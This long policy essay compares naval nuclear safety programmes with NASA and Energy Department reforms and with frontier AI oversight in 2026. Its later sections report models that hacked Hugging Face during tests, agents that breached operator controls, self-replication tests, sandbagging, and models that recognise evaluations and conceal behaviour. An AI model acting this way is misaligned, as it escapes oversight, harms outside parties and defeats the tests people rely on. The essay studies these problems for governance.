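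In the second benchmarking report, of July 2003, NASA's team observed that the flight readiness review could intimidate an engineer whose concern was not fully supported by data. It proposed a technical "court of appeal" that would also consider engineering judgement. The team also described three ways to make decisions that affect safety. NASA could let the project manager decide and everyone else appeal. It could give everyone in the room equal power to object. Or it could require the project manager, an independent engineer and an independent safety official to agree, which is close to SUBSAFE's arrangement.

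The report acknowledged that each extra veto reduces the project manager's authority, and therefore accountability, and pushes final responsibility for safety higher up. Rickover had much the same objection to shared responsibility.

Six weeks later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its findings. The board had studied Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the Air Force. It told NASA to set up an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

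This was a much bigger change for NASA than it sounds, because the agency had issued so many waivers. The board counted 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy it, in some cases only if a backup also failed. NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA could not simply adopt the Navy's refusal to grant waivers. Many of the shuttle's waivers covered parts that had no backup and that engineers could not redesign or replace, so enforcing the rules would have grounded the shuttle fleet. The Navy can restrict a submarine's depth until a shipyard fixes a fault, but a shuttle could only fly to orbit or stay on the ground. The Navy can also correct old mistakes when it builds new classes of submarine, while NASA was still flying a design from the 1970s.

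When a waiver seems justified, Naval Reactors usually broadens the requirement instead, on the grounds that it must have been too narrow. NASA could have eliminated its 3,233 waivers by broadening its requirements to fit the shuttle, without making the shuttle any safer. The Navy's low number of waivers is a good sign only because competent engineers with no schedule to meet set the requirements.

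NASA set up its authority in January 2005 under the agency's chief engineer. He delegated his power to "warrant holders", engineers who each controlled the standards for a system or a technical field. NASA apparently took the idea from the Navy, since in 2003 its team had listed NAVSEA's warrants as something to investigate further.

The arrangement lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who replaced O'Keefe in April 2005, gave the technical authority to the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, with a reporting line to the chief engineer. The engineers stayed outside the programmes' chain of command, and the programmes did not control their pay. But under rules NASA adopted in 2007, a programme manager who disagreed with them could "proceed at risk" while more senior people settled the dispute. A SUBSAFE programme manager can't do this, because the submarine isn't certified until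 everyone agrees.

Reviewers disagreed about NASA's progress. In August 2005 a task group under the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey accepted that NASA had met the requirement to plan an independent authority before flying again. Seven members, including William Wegner, formerly Rickover's deputy, added a much harsher statement about weak leadership at the agency. The shuttle had flown again that July, with the new authority in place, and had lost another large piece of foam, which missed the wing. NASA then stopped shuttle flights for a year.

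In the same year, Leveson and colleagues used a computer model to study how the authority might develop. In about three-quarters of 200 simulations, the authority kept risk under control for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed, and accidents followed. The results reflect the team's assumptions, and NASA replaced the original arrangement before anyone could test it.

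The clearest test of the revised system was the launch of *Discovery* in July 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam might again break off the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and *Discovery* flew safely.

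NASA had ended up closer to Naval Reactors, where the director hears the objections and decides, than to SUBSAFE, where an official could have stopped that launch. Griffin was an engineer himself, but he had no eight-year term to protect him from a president who wanted the shuttle flying. But the dissenters could now state their case to the top of the agency, which the engineers who wanted photographs in 2003 never managed to do.

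The shuttle made 22 flights after *Columbia* without losing another crew, and retired in 2011. This says little about the reforms. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

An unreformed NASA would probably have done just as well.

The exchange with the Navy also led to some practical cooperation. By December 2003 NASA and the Navy had agreed to share information about the quality of critical suppliers, and NASA (2003) announced a second agreement that let them join each other's engineering investigations. O'Connor signed it for NASA. These agreements were probably easy to reach because they threatened nobody's authority.

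### The Energy Department's weapons sites

The Energy Department should have found it easiest to copy Naval Reactors, which was already part of the department. But in 2003 it was planning to move away from that model at its nuclear weapons sites by giving field offices and contractors more responsibility for safety. After the *Columbia* accident, some of its managers were uneasy about similarities they saw with NASA, including a reliance on contractors and a pride in past achievements that could turn into overconfidence (Department of Energy, 2004). The head of the weapons agency appointed a team to assess whether the agency's safety culture was good enough.

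The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board held eight public hearings on the plans and took evidence from Naval Reactors and others. Naval Reactors' deputy director warned that its lessons might not carry over to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. In *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (May 2004), the board nevertheless urged the department to learn from the office's success and asked for a central, technically competent authority over nuclear safety requirements and waivers. It also cited a fire at the Rocky Flats site in Colorado, where managers had saved time by using a generic procedure instead of one written for the particular hazards.

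A technical report for the Board that December, *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004), gave the reasoning. It described how priorities at the weapons sites had swung between production and safety for decades. It suggested separating the department's responsibility for governing nuclear safety from its responsibility for getting the work done, which is closer to SUBSAFE's principle than to Rickover's. It also noted that risks had fallen after the Cold War partly because the sites were doing much less work. A better safety record after a reform could therefore reflect a lighter workload rather than the reform itself.

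The Department of Energy agreed to appoint Central Technical Authorities with "a strong and active role in assuring safety". In August 2005 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005) accepted the revised plan, with conditions, and expected it to make a nuclear accident less likely. The Board did not close the recommendation until May 2014. Even then, according to *Wrap Up* (Jacobson, 2014), it had not fully verified the part of the plan covering the government's own ability to oversee safety. The Board gave the department six months to report on that ability.

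## National-security bodies and frontier AI oversight in 2026

The Energy Department needed ten years to satisfy the Safety Board about nuclear safety at its weapons sites. The US government set up most of its current oversight of frontier AI between June and November 2026, relying mainly on security agencies and companies' promises.

Several of the bodies have new names. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in official federal language, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super intelligence" in an agency's title therefore just means AI.

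### Who tests the models

The civilian tester is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since 2025 it has had instructions to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release.

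The centre's latest public test, which is typical, is a chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale published it in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the 600 questions concern procedures with both harmless and dangerous uses. The benchmark is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice. Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Even when the models identified a question as possibly dangerous, they usually answered it. The benchmark concerns an adversary hazard, because the harm requires a person who wants to make a weapon.

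The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story from November. The government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

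The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has the larger role. On 2 June Trump ordered it and other departments to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an archive copy of the order, shows that the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or clearance.

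The administration finished the framework in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only participating companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

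Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might help attackers. But the NSA also sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that outsiders cannot catch its mistakes. She suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already work on classified projects and take no money from the AI developers. Her proposal would make the arrangement somewhat less like Naval Reactors, where one director sets and enforces the standards, and more like SUBSAFE, with its separation of powers, although the agencies would still make the final decisions.

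### How the government stopped a release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any power of clearance, his administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. The order relied on export controls, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. It took both models off the market, probably because a company that sells over the internet cannot easily check every customer's nationality.

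The administration lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen security. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks". In export law, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and worked with the company before the model's debut on 9 July.

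The government can therefore stop a release, at least temporarily, whatever the June order says about licensing. In Anthropic's case, it cited concerns about who might obtain the models. Export law would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that misbehaves on its own while its authorised American users are watching.

It is also hard to know how often such holds happen. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI gives no list of cases, and because it wants legislation, it has an interest in making the present system look arbitrary. The public record contains one clear hold and one request for a limited release. Even so, the complaint about criteria is fair, because a shipyard that fails a SUBSAFE audit can look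 up the requirement it missed, but an AI developer can't if the government has not written one down.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Cyberattacks are among the main risks the Accord covers, and its reference to behaviour means it could cover misalignment too. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it seems to have no legal force.

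When an electricity company ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still close its plant. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so if an AI company ignores a reviewer, the reviewer has no such agency to turn to.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of its charter, which gives the Force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count began with the announcement,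 the deadline would fall around the start of February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Nobody has announced a power to stop a release or to enforce the Accord.

Clayton, a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The law would bar him from running Naval Reactors, whose director must have a technical background. He might still be good at coordinating agencies, which is most of what Trump has asked him to do.

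His stated priorities are less reassuring. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compares the task to aviation, where he says the government promoted both flying and safety. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Congress struck most of the language about promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, and it had already abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly for combining the same duties. Naval Reactors combines them successfully, but it builds the machines itself and remains responsible for them for decades.

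The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This is ordinary work for prosecutors. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders also said the department would press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

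### Testing what a model can do and what it will do

Most of the official American testing measures ability. An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose two models both break into a practice network in 80 per cent of attempts when someone tells them to. The first also tries it without being told in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary tasks, and the second in 1 of every 100. A test of hacking skill gives both the same score. Over 100,000 ordinary tasks, however, the first would commit

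100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.8 = 8 break-ins

and the second 800. The skill test is still useful, because it shows how much damage a misaligned model could do, but it does not show how likely the model is to do it.

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases of its own. The incidents arose from the companies' own tests, and nobody had ordered an attack on an outside company.

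Security agencies did respond to this kind of event. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, on 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent seriously breaches its operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an adversary. That is close to a definition of an accident hazard, and the NSA, which exists largely to spy on foreign governments, helped write it. The guidance is evidence against the claim that security bodies cannot recognise harms that involve no enemy. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that they put their strongest powers elsewhere, since the guidance is advice and the June hold was an order.

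### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has "security" in its name, unlike CAISI, and has a broader programme. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the defence ministry or an intelligence agency, though it works with the security services.

Since its renaming, the institute has studied harms with no clear perpetrator, which the Center for AI Policy had feared it would ignore. In April 2025 its staff published *RepliBench*, 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The best model they tried could do many of the steps, such as renting computing power, but the researchers judged that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which began with more than £15 million for outside research into making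 AI systems follow their developers' intentions.

Another of its experiments concerned a problem much like the one at the Tacoma foundry, where the person being checked could fake the result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell honest and deceptive models apart.

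The British institute can't stop a release either. It sees unreleased models because companies let it, and a company that dislikes its findings could in principle stop cooperating. But it has people who can follow the technical argument, with more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year.

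| Body | Mandate | Power to stop a release | Technical staff | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary testing and guidance | None | Few; no permanent head | Guidance only; its recent public test covers misuse |
| NSA, under the June order | Classified tests of hacking | None under that order | Large, expert in computer security | Not a stated aim of the tests |
| Commerce Department | Export controls | Yes, by requiring a licence | Not public for the June decision | Not a stated ground |
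| Outside reviewers under the Accord | Review of companies' own controls | None in law | Not announced | Possibly, through reviews of behaviour |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordination and a report | None announced | Not announced | No testing role announced |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Testing and research | None | More than 100 | Yes, with misuse, cyber and weapons |

No body in the table has both the staff to test for misalignment and the power to act on the result. The British institute's name describes its work poorly, and the critics who judged it by that name were probably wrong.

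### Who wants a Rickover for AI

The most direct proposal to copy Naval Reactors concerns naval weapons. Soon after the Pentagon founded its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, two serving officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, proposed in War on the Rocks a Navy office to develop and maintain AI for combat. They complained that the Navy's AI work was small, scientific and slow, and kept losing money to older programmes. Rickover had put a nuclear submarine to sea within eight years, and they wanted someone equally stubborn to do the same for AI.

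The proposal copied Rickover's methods in some detail. The office's leader would report to the Chief of Naval Operations and control its structure, training and staffing. An agreement with the Joint Center would provide a second source of authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission had for Rickover. Operators would study the theory of AI as reactor operators study physics, learn not to trust algorithms blindly, and receive bonuses like the Navy's "nuke pay". Accountable military officers, not the contractors, would oversee the weapons.

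Naval Reactors crews follow the written procedure or stop work. McLemore and Jimenez thought operators of AI weapons would need more freedom, because war is confusing and switching a system off in the middle of a fight may not be the safest choice. They may be right about combat, but their programme would be less strict than the one whose accident record they cite. They were mainly interested in Rickover as a man who got things built. The Pentagon merged the Joint Center into a larger office in 2022, which removed the partner they had in mind.

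Writers on frontier AI have borrowed more from the atomic bomb and its control than from the nuclear Navy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would and should take charge of building superintelligence. He compared leaving it to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thought a single national project could protect its secrets better, would have a proper chain of command, and could use a lead over China to spend time on safety. His argument depends on the government using its lead that way, and the Manhattan Project is weak evidence that it would, because that project worked against a deadline. A government in a race might use its lead to go faster.

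In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a simpler recommendation, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The recommendation dealt with contracts, funding and priority for supplies. It resembles Rickover's work on zirconium production more than his close supervision, which included checking every letter.

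In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect the most capable AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. In 2026 Brockman signed the White House Accord for OpenAI. The accord includes outside reviews but gives no one the power to restrict anything.

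ARI's blueprint is in some ways closer to naval practice than these proposals are, though it does not use the naval analogy. Its rules would cover developers that train with at least 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. These developers would have to address misalignment and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. A standing team of government examiners would inspect each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. If examiners and a company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the disagreement, as in SUBSAFE certification. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The blueprint would let the government stop a release because of a model's behaviour, under published criteria, but Congress has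 not enacted it.

### Doubts about the nuclear analogy

Critics of the comparison have mostly focused on treaties and limits on the spread of technology. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology with no close equivalent to enriched uranium, which few countries can make and inspectors can track. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few approved developers would be hard to enforce and make society fragile, because everyone would depend on those few. They preferred strengthening defences against misuse wherever it occurs.

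These objections apply much less to a programme for running dangerous machines safely. McLemore and Jimenez also described AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and gave this as a reason to study nuclear propulsion. Both sides can be right, because atomic energy is used in both reactors and bombs. The sceptics' point still limits how far a naval office could reach, because the Navy is the only customer for its reactors, while millions of people use frontier models for purposes nobody chose in advance.

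Another objection applies to any national project, even one with strict safety rules. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that centralising the work would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Rickover's long tenure somewhat supports this worry, since few people in the Navy could overrule him. Society could tolerate such independence in a man who controlled submarine engines, but it would be much more dangerous in someone who controlled the world's most capable AI systems.

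Most of the literature Hatz reviewed is about building or controlling nuclear weapons, so it is little help in judging whether an office like Rickover's could oversee an AI company.

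## Which conditions carry over to AI

An office like Rickover's could oversee AI only if the conditions that helped it in the Navy also hold for AI, or if a government could create them. The naval record suggests eight such conditions. Each programme dealt with a narrow hazard, and engineers could write requirements to control it and check that they were met. The technology was well understood and changed slowly. The Navy owned the machines and commanded the people who ran them, and as the only customer it bore the loss when one failed. Someone could stop work regardless of the schedule. The programmes chose their staff carefully and kept them for years. Inspectors could verify the evidence, and Congress protected Naval Reactors from superiors who might have weakened it.

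Nobody has shown that a programme needs all eight conditions. The evidence is strongest for the power to stop work. At the Army's reactor in Idaho and on the destroyers in Japan, people had noticed the problems, but nobody who wanted to stop could do so. For most of the other conditions, the evidence is only that two successful programmes had them. American civil reactors have become much safer without a single owner or a military chain of command. If AI lacks one of the conditions, that is therefore a reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that oversight would fail.

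### How much the successful organisations knew

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation can run complex and dangerous technology for long without a disaster. Perrow, who developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, thought two properties made a system prone to accidents. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, so people have little time to respond. Perrow argued that a system with both would sooner or later have an accident that nobody could foresee, and that nobody should build such a system if the accident would be catastrophic. *Thresher* fits his description well, at least in the Navy's account, because flooding, a reactor shutdown and ice in the air pipes combined within minutes.

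Other researchers replied with examples of organisations that seemed to manage such systems. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed this reliability to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, staff on the spot who could act without asking permission, constant learning from near misses and simulations, and plenty of backups. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

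Leveson, whose account of SUBSAFE is favourable, thinks both theories are wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. They agree that backups can cause accidents. The fuel at Fermi 1 partly melted because a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. They can also prepare for accidents they have not foreseen. A ship's lifeboats, for example, work whatever made the ship sink, and the emergency blow system the Navy fitted after *Thresher* is useful for the same reason.

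Dulac and colleagues' criticism of the high-reliability school matters more for AI. They argue that the organisations it praised were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake, and the researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations make decisions "in a context of nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". With that much knowledge, Dulac and colleagues say, ordinary safety engineering can do most of what is needed to keep operations safe. Safety is harder for organisations with incomplete knowledge, such as NASA, which had known for two decades that foam fell off the shuttle's fuel tank and still did not fully understand why.

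Dulac and colleagues also doubt the label "high-reliability organisation". One researcher defined it as an organisation that could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times and did not. Because almost any dangerous business that has survived would meet that definition, they would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

Naval Reactors did not start with nearly full knowledge of its technology, which partly answers the objection about knowledge. Rickover had to find out how to make zirconium in quantity, and his engineers learned from prototypes on land before they sent reactors to sea. An organisation can therefore acquire the knowledge if it moves carefully and its machines obey physics that scientists already understand.

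AI developers are much further from that point. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with five older industries, describes today's models as grown instead of designed. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody chooses what each number does. Developers therefore have no blueprint showing how the model will behave in new situations. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has so far given only limited help.

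### A narrow hazard and a slow technology

SUBSAFE's staff can write checkable requirements because the programme addresses only one kind of disaster. Misalignment is not limited in this way, since it could appear in any task a general-purpose model performs.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that an autopilot is dangerous only in relation to a particular aeroplane, its crew and the weather, so American regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and examine software only as part of them. The company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know where its customers will use it, so it cannot list the hazards. They add that listing hazards is hard even in aviation, and attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in the requirements rather than in checking that the aircraft met them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the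 designers had not properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

A government could choose a narrow hazard to certify against. For example, it could certify only that an AI agent stays inside the systems its operators have authorised, or only that nobody can steal a model's weights. Everything outside the chosen hazard would then go uncertified, as navigation does under SUBSAFE.

Slowing the technology down is harder. NAVSEA notes that the Navy spent about a decade researching safety methods after *Thresher* and did not issue SUBSAFE's requirements manual until 1974. A similar ten-year effort for AI that ended in 2026 would have begun before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus,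 and that some emerging safety practices conflict with established risk management. Regulators can't create that consensus, though they can require companies to use methods that experts agree on.

Regulators could set conditions on the pace of AI development. *Certified Safe*, a proposal that borrows from the certification of new aircraft designs, would require a developer to get permission before training a model above a certain size. The developer would have to supply a timeline and a forecast of the model's abilities, and the regulator would monitor the training. A pause at each stage would give reviewers time to catch up with one model, but it would not help them much with the next if that one worked differently.

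The Navy has a separate certification programme for submarines that steer by computer. It seems a good precedent for overseeing AI, although the steering software had a written specification to check against, which a language model lacks.

### Who owns the machine and who pays

Naval Reactors can order a shipyard to stop work because the Navy owns the reactor. A government that oversees AI companies will usually not own their property or employ their staff.

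Civil nuclear power suggests that ownership is not essential if the regulator has strong enough powers. Management at the Peach Bottom station changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends a similar arrangement, in which public servants can demand information from a company and have discretion to act on it. This suits industries that regulators do not yet understand, because it lets them learn as they go and avoid making rules too early. Legislators could create it with one statute. It would give the government less control than Rickover had, because examiners could see a company's documents but not choose its engineers.

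A single national AI project would come closer to the naval arrangement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends board-approved limits on the authority of automated research systems, oversight that becomes stricter as AI speeds up the research, and using automated researchers to work on safety as well as on more capable models. Government ownership would make such rules easier to enforce, but owning the models would not be enough to understand how they work. Government ownership also does not guarantee safety, as the Soviet navy's submarine accidents showed.

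The Navy loses the submarine, the crew and the mission when something goes wrong, so it has a strong reason to pay for safety. Much of the harm from AI, by contrast, would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a test in which Hugging Face had no part. The company reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

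Liability law is the usual way to make a company feel such losses. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. They argue that developers disclose so little about their tests and decisions that it would be hard to establish who was liable, so they propose documentation that an outsider could use later. That would help with ordinary accidents. For very large ones, a company can lose only what it has. Suppose that releasing a model would earn $500 million and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

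$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion,

or twice the gain. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is at most $100 million, and the release looks like good business. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though insurers also have limits. Here, policy can create only a weak copy of the naval condition.

### Who can stop work, and for how long

Dulac and colleagues point out that a sailor on an aircraft carrier who can cancel a landing cannot order one. This authority is safe to delegate because a mistaken cancellation delays the landing by only a few minutes. They also note that the Navy can keep a submarine in port for a long time in peacetime, while NASA was under pressure from Congress and its own budget to keep launching.

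AI companies are under similar commercial pressure. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five developers' published safety policies, Collman, Rogero and Brewer praise Anthropic's original policy for promising to arrange its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. They wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would most likely be disastrous. Anthropic had removed the promise by March 2025. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had also weakened its pledge to pause at all. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its writer's disagreements with people at AI companies about whether a company can speed up now and pause later if its staff have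 never accepted a plan for stopping. The writer doubts it can, and the naval record supports that doubt, since staff at a SUBSAFE yard expect to stop because they have done so many times over small things.

A legislature could give an outside body the power to stop a release, but much would depend on whether a late review also held up the release. A proposed American framework would require developers to submit models to the government's testing centre before release, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre's staff could keep up. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine without a certificate stays in port however busy the auditors are. A similar rule for AI could hold up harmless products for months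 if the agency had too few examiners, and *Boise* shows how long a queue can get.

Naval Reactors could say no to powerful people partly because the law protected its director. No AI body has similar protection, and the American testing centre lost one director within days of hiring him. This condition would be easy to legislate, with a fixed term, a technical qualification and direct access to Congress. But Congress wrote Rickover's arrangement into law only after the office had run reactors at sea for almost 30 years. A new AI office would get the protection before it had a track record, which would also make a bad director hard to remove. A shorter first term might be a reasonable compromise.

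Long service also carries over less well to AI. Yang notes that Rickover remains the longest-serving officer in American naval history. He and his senior staff grew more useful over the years because a reactor class lasts for decades. An AI expert who spends ten years in a government office, away from the newest models, may know less than a recent recruit from a company. An oversight body would probably need a small permanent core, plus people who come from industry for two or three years. The people from industry would bring conflicts of interest of the kind Rickover tried to keep out.

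The number of developers and government staff involved is at least manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. Naval Reactors ran its headquarters with a few hundred people. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired specialists from leading AI companies, so a government that pays enough can create this condition.

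### When the thing under test may recognise the test

The most important difference between a submarine and a frontier AI system is that the AI system, unlike a weld, can detect that it is being inspected and may change its behaviour. This undermines the condition SUBSAFE depends on most, which is verifiable evidence.

Collman and colleagues observe that in mature industries the system under assessment cannot subvert the assessment. People can still falsify results, as Elaine Thomas did with steel tests for 30 years, but retesting a sample would have exposed her. By contrast, if a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, a second test will give the same wrong answer even if the examiner is honest.

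Several measurements show that models can often tell when they are being tested, including CNAS's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the same year that believing they were being evaluated led models to take fewer covert actions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

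These findings mean that a good test result no longer establishes how a model will behave in real use. They do not show that the models are plotting. Many tests are unrealistic, and a model that comments on this may simply be reading the test carefully. It may also behave just as well in real use.

An invented example shows how much evidence is lost. If an agent makes no attempt to leave its environment in 30,000 independent tests, the rule that gave an upper bound for reactor accidents puts its true rate below

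3/30,000 = 1 in 10,000

with 95 per cent confidence. Now suppose that the agent recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 6,000 tests say anything about its behaviour elsewhere, so the bound rises to

3/6,000 = 1 in 2,000.

If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The examiner does not know which case applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Collman and colleagues add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour have sometimes also found signs that the model was trying to conceal it. They worry that a given behaviour may be detectable for only a short period.

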